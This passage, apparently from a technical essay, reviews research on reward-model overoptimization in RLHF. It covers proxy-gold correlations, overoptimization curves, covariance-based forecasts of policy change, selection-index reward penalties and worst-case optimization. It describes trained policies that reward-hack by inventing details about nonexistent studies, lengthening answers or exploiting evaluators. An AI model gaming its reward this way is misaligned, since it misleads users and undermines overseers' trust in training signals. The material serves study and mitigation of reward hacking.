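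Noise in the results lowers correlations. If a share s of the variance in outcomes reflects real differences, even a perfect predictor of those differences has an expected correlation with the outcomes of only about √s. The nine matched reward models in RewardBench 2 produced PPO scores with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If repeating a run typically changed its score by 0.3 points, s would be 0.41 and the highest expected correlation would be 0.64. Best-of-n results contain less of this noise.

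A narrow range of reward-model scores lowers the correlation further. Benchmark scores have a standard deviation of about 19 points across the 12 matched models, but only about 6 across the nine good ones, which exclude the three with reversed preferences. If the relationship were linear with constant scatter, that narrowing alone would reduce the best-of-16 correlation from 0.93 to about 0.6 and the PPO correlation from 0.88 to about 0.5. The actual correlations for the nine are 0.71 and −0.26, and with so few models the interval around −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49. The narrow range and small sample are therefore enough to explain the most striking gap in the published data.

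A low correlation can have causes other than noise. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and correlated at 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. A stricter score that also depends on whether the reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95. Very noisy results would have limited both correlations, so accuracy evidently missed a real difference between these reward models.

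Results can also level off for reasons other than the reward model. In RewardBench 2, PPO with any of the nine matched models brought the policy to about the same score as a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data (60.3). Perhaps the policy had already gained nearly all it could from that data, so a better reward model could add little. The effect of the reward model also depends on the task. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than training with a 7-billion-parameter one, but on programming tests the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

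### What each account predicts

The PPO result in RewardBench 2 could have occurred because the proxy-gold correlation fell during training, the scores varied too little, the lineage was mismatched or the policy had reached its limit. A single score for each trained policy is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

*Nemotron-Cascade* comes closer because it examines the training curves. The policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. A direct demonstration would measure both proxy and gold reward on responses from successive versions of the policy.

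The accounts can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Account | Training is short | Rewards are rescaled | Accuracy is measured on the starting policy's own responses | Training is long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing correlation | Accuracy predicts training almost as well as best-of-n | The policy follows much the same path, faster or slower | Early predictions improve, later ones may not | Predictions get worse, and gold reward may fall |
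| Low reward variance | Accuracy predicts poorly, and variance and accuracy together predict well | The gap shrinks if rescaling gives every reward model the same spread on each prompt | The gap remains | Slow reward models catch up, and the gap shrinks |
| Unrepresentative benchmark responses | The benchmark predicts both uses poorly | No change | Predictions improve for both uses | No further change, unless the policy's responses change |
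| Noise and narrow ranges | Correlations are low because gains are small | No change | Little change | Correlations rise if the results spread out, and stay low if they level off |

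## Forecasting what happens as optimization pressure rises

Testing the competing accounts requires measuring gold reward throughout a training run. Gao and colleagues published detailed gold-reward curves in 2022. Researchers have since tried to forecast part of the curve before training starts.

### The curves from 2022

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. After trying several formulas, Gao and colleagues found that these two fitted the gain in gold reward well:

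- Best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d)

Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the reward model. The first curve has a slope of α − 2βd, and the second has a slope of α − β − β · log d. Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
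| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The coefficient α describes the early response. For best-of-n it is the initial slope, and for reinforcement learning it is the gain at a divergence of 1 nat, where log d is zero. The reinforcement learning formula fails as d approaches zero, where its slope becomes infinite. The coefficient β describes how quickly the returns decay. If proxy and gold reward were jointly normal, the gain from training would be linear in d, with α equal to √2 · ρ · σ_G and β equal to zero. A test on the starting policy's responses therefore helps estimate α, but β depends on what the normal model leaves out.

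Gao and colleagues fitted the curves for reward models of many sizes, using a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models thus gave gains similar to those from smaller ones early in training, but the gains lasted longer. We would expect this if reward models differ mainly in how well their scores hold up as the policy changes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the formula is least reliable near the start, where α matters most.

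In the reinforcement learning formula, a small change in β has a large effect on where gold reward peaks and how high. If α is three times β, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 55 nats. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats and raises it by about a quarter. In the best-of-n formula, the same change increases the KL divergence at the peak by only 23% and the peak reward by 11%. Two reward models that look almost the same early in reinforcement learning could therefore lead to very different peaks in gold reward.

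Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula as a forecast. They chose it using samples of up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). However, that forecast extended a curve they had already measured, whereas a benchmark score has to predict the curve before anyone has optimized against the reward model.

### More divergence does not mean more pressure

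The 2022 results don't fit neatly with the idea that reinforcement learning does more damage than best-of-n simply because it selects more strongly. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n had gained more gold reward than PPO and was also closer to overoptimization. PPO used far more divergence to achieve the same effect, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that divergence probably came from changes unrelated to reward.

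The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward. PPO had less gold reward than best-of-n at first, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. So reinforcement learning does not in general gain less gold reward per point of proxy reward, but it can keep raising proxy reward long after best-of-n would need an impractical number of samples.

The KL penalty made little difference to this trade-off. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence was the same. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

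They also tested whether a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimization. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss gave similar gold reward at n = 1,000, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. This is consistent with accuracy predicting best-of-n gains well, but they did not report the same comparison for PPO. Reward models of every size did barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

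### What later experiments added

The two limits that Aouad and colleagues derived for normal rewards, one from the KL divergence and one from the amount of preference data, combine into a single bound on the gain:

σ_G · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of labelled responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

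They measured how the peak gold reward depends on M by increasing M from 600 to 300,000, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peaks, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the data show that returns diminish very quickly but don't determine the exact formula. None of these experiments trained a policy, so developers shouldn't apply the budget in nats directly to PPO, which uses divergence much less efficiently.

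In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that gold reward stopped rising during training but hardly fell. They trained two small policies, built on Qwen and Llama models, for 600 steps with RLOO and a KL penalty of 0.005. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while proxy reward continued to rise. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, and a run with a weaker penalty of 0.001 did show a larger late decline, of 0.067 standard deviations. This is consistent with the decline Gao and colleagues saw with no penalty.

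In a small comparison from the same experiment, two equally accurate proxies led to similar amounts of overoptimization but opposite faults. Wang and colleagues used one proxy built on Qwen and one built on Llama, each of which ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. For each policy, the two proxies led to similar shares of unmatched gain (0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policy, 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policy). When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained with the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained with the Llama proxy did so only 17% to 30% of the time, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

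It is also relevant to the mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2, whose lineage differed from the policy's. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. This bias did not grow with optimization, and the share of unmatched gain was about the same whether or not the policy and reward model were related. But all their reward models were trained on responses from all three model families in the study, so differences in training data could still explain the RewardBench 2 result.

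### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

The most direct test of a forecast made before training comes from a follow-up by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They asked how a policy would change if a developer replaced its reward model with an edited one. Their forecast for any feature of the responses, such as length, is

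change in feature ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(feature, new reward − old reward)

The covariance is taken over the current policy's responses to one prompt, and κ is a constant that reflects how far training has gone. This is the small-step form of the Price equation, applied to the difference between two reward models.

The researchers started from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, each already trained for 600 steps. They made eight altered copies of the proxy that gave more or less credit for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and a control copy with the original values. Before the main runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all the reward models and recorded their forecasts. They then trained every policy with every reward model for 200 steps, 54 runs in total.

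Two of the altered reward models made responses so long that many hit the length limit, and the analysis plan excluded such cases. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had the same sign in all six policies. It also explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length by steps 160 to 200. The 82% depends on a value of κ fitted to each feature after the runs, so it measures how well the forecast captured relative sizes.

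For a rival forecast, the researchers measured how much each reward model's score fell when they deleted a feature, then combined those values with the covariances between features. This has the same form as Lande's matrix version of the breeder's equation. The forecast did worse, explaining 50% of the change overall but only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the direct covariance. Length was not among the features they could delete, yet longer responses tended to contain more headers. Breeders have the same problem when selection acts on a trait they left out of the matrix.

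The forecast also worked for ordinary improvements to the reward model. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy, which had trained on 3,000 pairs, with three better ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. Using the values of κ from the earlier runs, the forecast explained 66% of the change in features. When they repeated the main experiment with GRPO, it explained 75%.

### The ranking that reversed

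Features matter less than whether the responses get better, so Wang and colleagues made the same forecast for the proxy-gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward after putting both on a common scale. They measured every policy's gap with the original proxy, even if they had trained the policy with a different reward model. The table gives averages over the six policies, relative to the control. A positive change means the gap widened.

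| Credit for headers | Credit for lists | Credit for summaries | Forecast covariance | Change at steps 20–30 | Change at steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Lowered | Raised | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Raised | Lowered | Lowered | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Raised | Raised | Raised | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Raised | Raised | Lowered | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Lowered | Lowered | Lowered | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
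| Lowered | Raised | Lowered | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

At steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six reward models correctly except for swapping the first two (Spearman 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The last reward model narrowed the gap most at first but later widened it most, so a developer who chose it after a 30-step trial would have picked the worst of the six.

With only six reward models, chance would produce a correlation of −0.77 or lower about one time in 20. But the ranking also reversed for each of the six policies separately and in the repeat with GRPO (−0.83). In another repeat, the researchers gave all the reward models the same initial spread of scores. The ranking still reversed (−0.60), so differences in reward variance don't explain the reversal.

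The forecast correctly predicted that each of the three better reward models would narrow the gap and raise gold reward, and it ranked them correctly both early and late. Three items would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, but the directions were also right in all 18 combinations of reward model and policy. The order may have held partly because the real differences were larger, so a late drift of the same size was less likely to change it. The forecast covariances for two of the upgrades were −0.033 and −0.065, while those for the altered reward models were all within 0.009 of zero.

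### How far the policy travels

Almost all of the late change in the gap came from gold reward, since the original proxy's scores moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The features that the researchers tracked do not explain the change, so something else about the responses had become worse. If those features had kept their starting relationship with the gap, the changes in them would have narrowed it by 0.011 on average, but it widened by 0.118.

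How far a policy had moved, measured by the KL divergence it had accumulated beyond the control, was the best indicator of how much the gap widened (Spearman 0.89). The two reward models that gave less credit for headers moved the policies furthest, and by the end headers had fallen two to three times as much as forecast. The starting policies used about 16 headers and bold phrases per response, so these reward models were penalizing something the policies did all the time.

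Wang and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the results, so they ran a new test. They raised the credit for formatting in one reward model and lowered it by the same amount in another. As expected, the policy moved further after the cut in all nine comparisons, but gold reward did not fall in proportion to the distance. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but probably not the cause by itself.

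They then sampled responses from the policies at step 400 and recalculated the covariances with the same reward models. With a KL penalty of 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had roughly doubled since the start. With a penalty of 0.005, it had changed sign, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting was encouraging it, relative to the control. This is the clearest measurement so far of a selection pressure reversing during a language model's training, although the covariance involved formatting rather than gold reward.

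All these results come from one set-up, with a single 1.7-billion-parameter policy family, similar reward models and mostly 200-step runs. A related check shows that the proxy-gold gap is easier to forecast than quality. For 13 reward schemes from the earlier study, whose outcomes the researchers already knew, the covariance ranked changes in the gap almost perfectly (0.97 at step 100) but changes in gold reward poorly (0.40). The researchers could see at a checkpoint that the incentive had changed but could not predict the change before training.

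### Measuring again during training

These findings suggest a procedure for a developer who can afford some gold measurements, from people or from a stronger model.

1. Before training, sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy. Score them with the proxy and the gold measure, and average the covariance within each prompt.
2. For a smaller set of prompts, draw many more responses and check the gold reward of those with the highest proxy scores.
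3. Repeat both measurements at checkpoints, spaced by KL divergence as well as by training steps.
4. Stop or retrain the reward model when the covariance approaches zero.

Sampling error is manageable in the first step. With 200 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and standardized scores, the average covariance has a standard error of about 0.02 if we ignore differences between prompts. The second step is meant to catch rare responses that the proxy overrates.

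If the slope of gold reward on proxy reward has fallen along with the covariance, the better remedy is to retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new responses. The formula by Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same for every new reward model.

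The first checkpoint should come early. *Better Call Reward* trained a legal model against a score for citations, legal jargon and length, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% in the first 45 of 476 steps. The gold measure must also be independent of the proxy. The study's warning score depended mostly on length, which the training was already pushing up, and by the end the score was near its maximum for almost every answer, right or wrong.

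Two other approaches aim to give earlier warning of reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested how well a model in training could predict which wrong answers its evaluator would accept. This ability forecast when hacking would begin and how severe it would be, even while visible hacking was still rare. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that, on programming tasks, the initial rate of hacking did not determine when it would take over. The onset varied a lot even between repeated runs, so the paper used smaller runs to simulate a range of likely onset times. Using this simulator to order the training tasks let training continue 96.6% longer without hacking.

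Researchers have not yet tested the four-step procedure as a whole. The closest evidence comes from the rent-seeking experiments. During training, Wang and colleagues checked a random share of responses by replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward, and they subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated the response. They then measured how often other language models preferred each trained policy's responses to the starting policy's. The trained policy won 66.6% of comparisons with no checks, 67.2% with heavy fines and 2% of responses checked, and 71.4% with light fines and 20% checked. Frequent checks with light fines therefore helped more than rare checks with heavy fines, even though the expected fine was the same.

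The two approaches also need similar numbers of gold scores. A 600-step run in that study produced about 307,000 responses, so checking 5% of them took roughly 15,000 gold scores. Five checkpoint measurements, each with 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, would take 16,000.

### Selection indices and reward penalties

Developers often respond to a side effect by adding a term to the reward, such as a penalty for length. Breeders have a more systematic method, the selection index. The weights that give the largest expected improvement in total value are

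b = P⁻¹Ga

where a lists the economic value of one unit of each trait, G is the genetic matrix from Lande's equation and P is its phenotypic counterpart. In practice breeders have to estimate the quantities that Hazel listed, and Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021) distinguishes the optimum index, calculated from true values, from the Smith-Hazel index, calculated from estimates.

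The best weights usually differ from the economic values. If two unrelated traits are equally valuable and equally variable, but have heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the first should get five times the weight of the second. A developer who adds separate scores for helpfulness, factual accuracy and style, weighted only by importance, is using what breeders call a base index, which ignores how reliable each score is and how the qualities vary together.

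In 1959, Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog introduced the restricted index, which improves some traits while holding others constant. Its weights must give the index zero covariance with the restricted trait's breeding value. In the hypothetical herd described earlier, yield and fertility had heritabilities of 0.25 and 0.04 and a genetic correlation of −0.5. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, fertility needs 1.25 times the weight of yield to stay constant. Yield then improves only 43% as fast as under selection on yield alone. Itoh and Yamada compared three indices for a related goal, improving several traits in fixed proportions, and proved that they are equivalent.

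The same reasoning gives a length penalty that should hold length constant at first. Under the small-step rule, the penalty per word must equal

Cov(length, proxy reward) / Var(length)

calculated over the policy's own responses to each prompt and averaged. The penalty also changes the expected gain in gold reward, by an amount proportional to the penalty times the covariance between length and gold reward. If longer answers really are better on average, suppressing length sacrifices quality.

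This seems to have happened in the rent-seeking experiments. A length penalty reduced the Qwen policy's win rate from 66.6% to 60.4%, and gold reward tended to rise slightly with length for the Qwen policies. Using the lower of two proxies' scores did not help either, giving a win rate of 61.4% with responses that averaged 728 tokens.

A restricted index holds a trait constant only while the covariances stay the same, so breeders need to recalculate its weights as the population changes. Holstein breeders reversed the decline in fertility by continuing to measure it. Reward penalties also need to be rechecked and adjusted as the policy changes, especially when they target something the policy does often. Of the altered reward models, the one that reduced the credit for headers looked best after 30 steps and worst after 200.

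### Training for the worst case

Another approach assumes that the developer knows only the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the starting policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst gold reward consistent with that correlation.

The worst case follows from the Price equation. Put both rewards in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation. Gold reward is then r times the proxy reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward. The proxy then contributes r · m to Cov(w, gold), the gain in gold reward, where w is again each response's new probability divided by its old one. The remainder can reduce it most if it is lowest exactly where w exceeds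 what a straight line in the proxy would give. The guaranteed gain is therefore

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where χ² is the variance of w over the starting policy's responses. If w is a straight line in the proxy, as in a single small step, the second term is zero and any positive correlation guarantees a gain. Stronger optimization makes w much more uneven. The next table gives the correlation needed to guarantee any gain at all when proxy rewards are normally distributed and gold reward can have any shape.

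| Optimization | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.42 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.99 |
| Training by reweighting, 1 nat | 0.83 |
| Training by reweighting, 10 nats | More than 0.9999999 |

If the two rewards were jointly normal, any positive correlation would be enough in every row. How useful a measured correlation is therefore depends heavily on assumptions about responses that were rare when it was measured, and by 10 nats it depends almost entirely on them.

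Liu and colleagues maximize this guaranteed gain directly. They tested their method in five environments, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and a language model trained with a 70-million-parameter proxy and scored by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They mainly compared it with the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. The new method had roughly similar true rewards and better worst-case rewards, which is unsurprising because it optimized for worst-case reward.

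The guarantee fails for actions that the starting policy never takes, because a correlation measured under that policy places no limit on their gold reward. Developers must also choose r without an established method. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was r = 0.4 for the language model. Developers could estimate r by measuring the correlation on the starting policy's responses, but a low value makes the method cautious and a value that is too high removes the guarantee.
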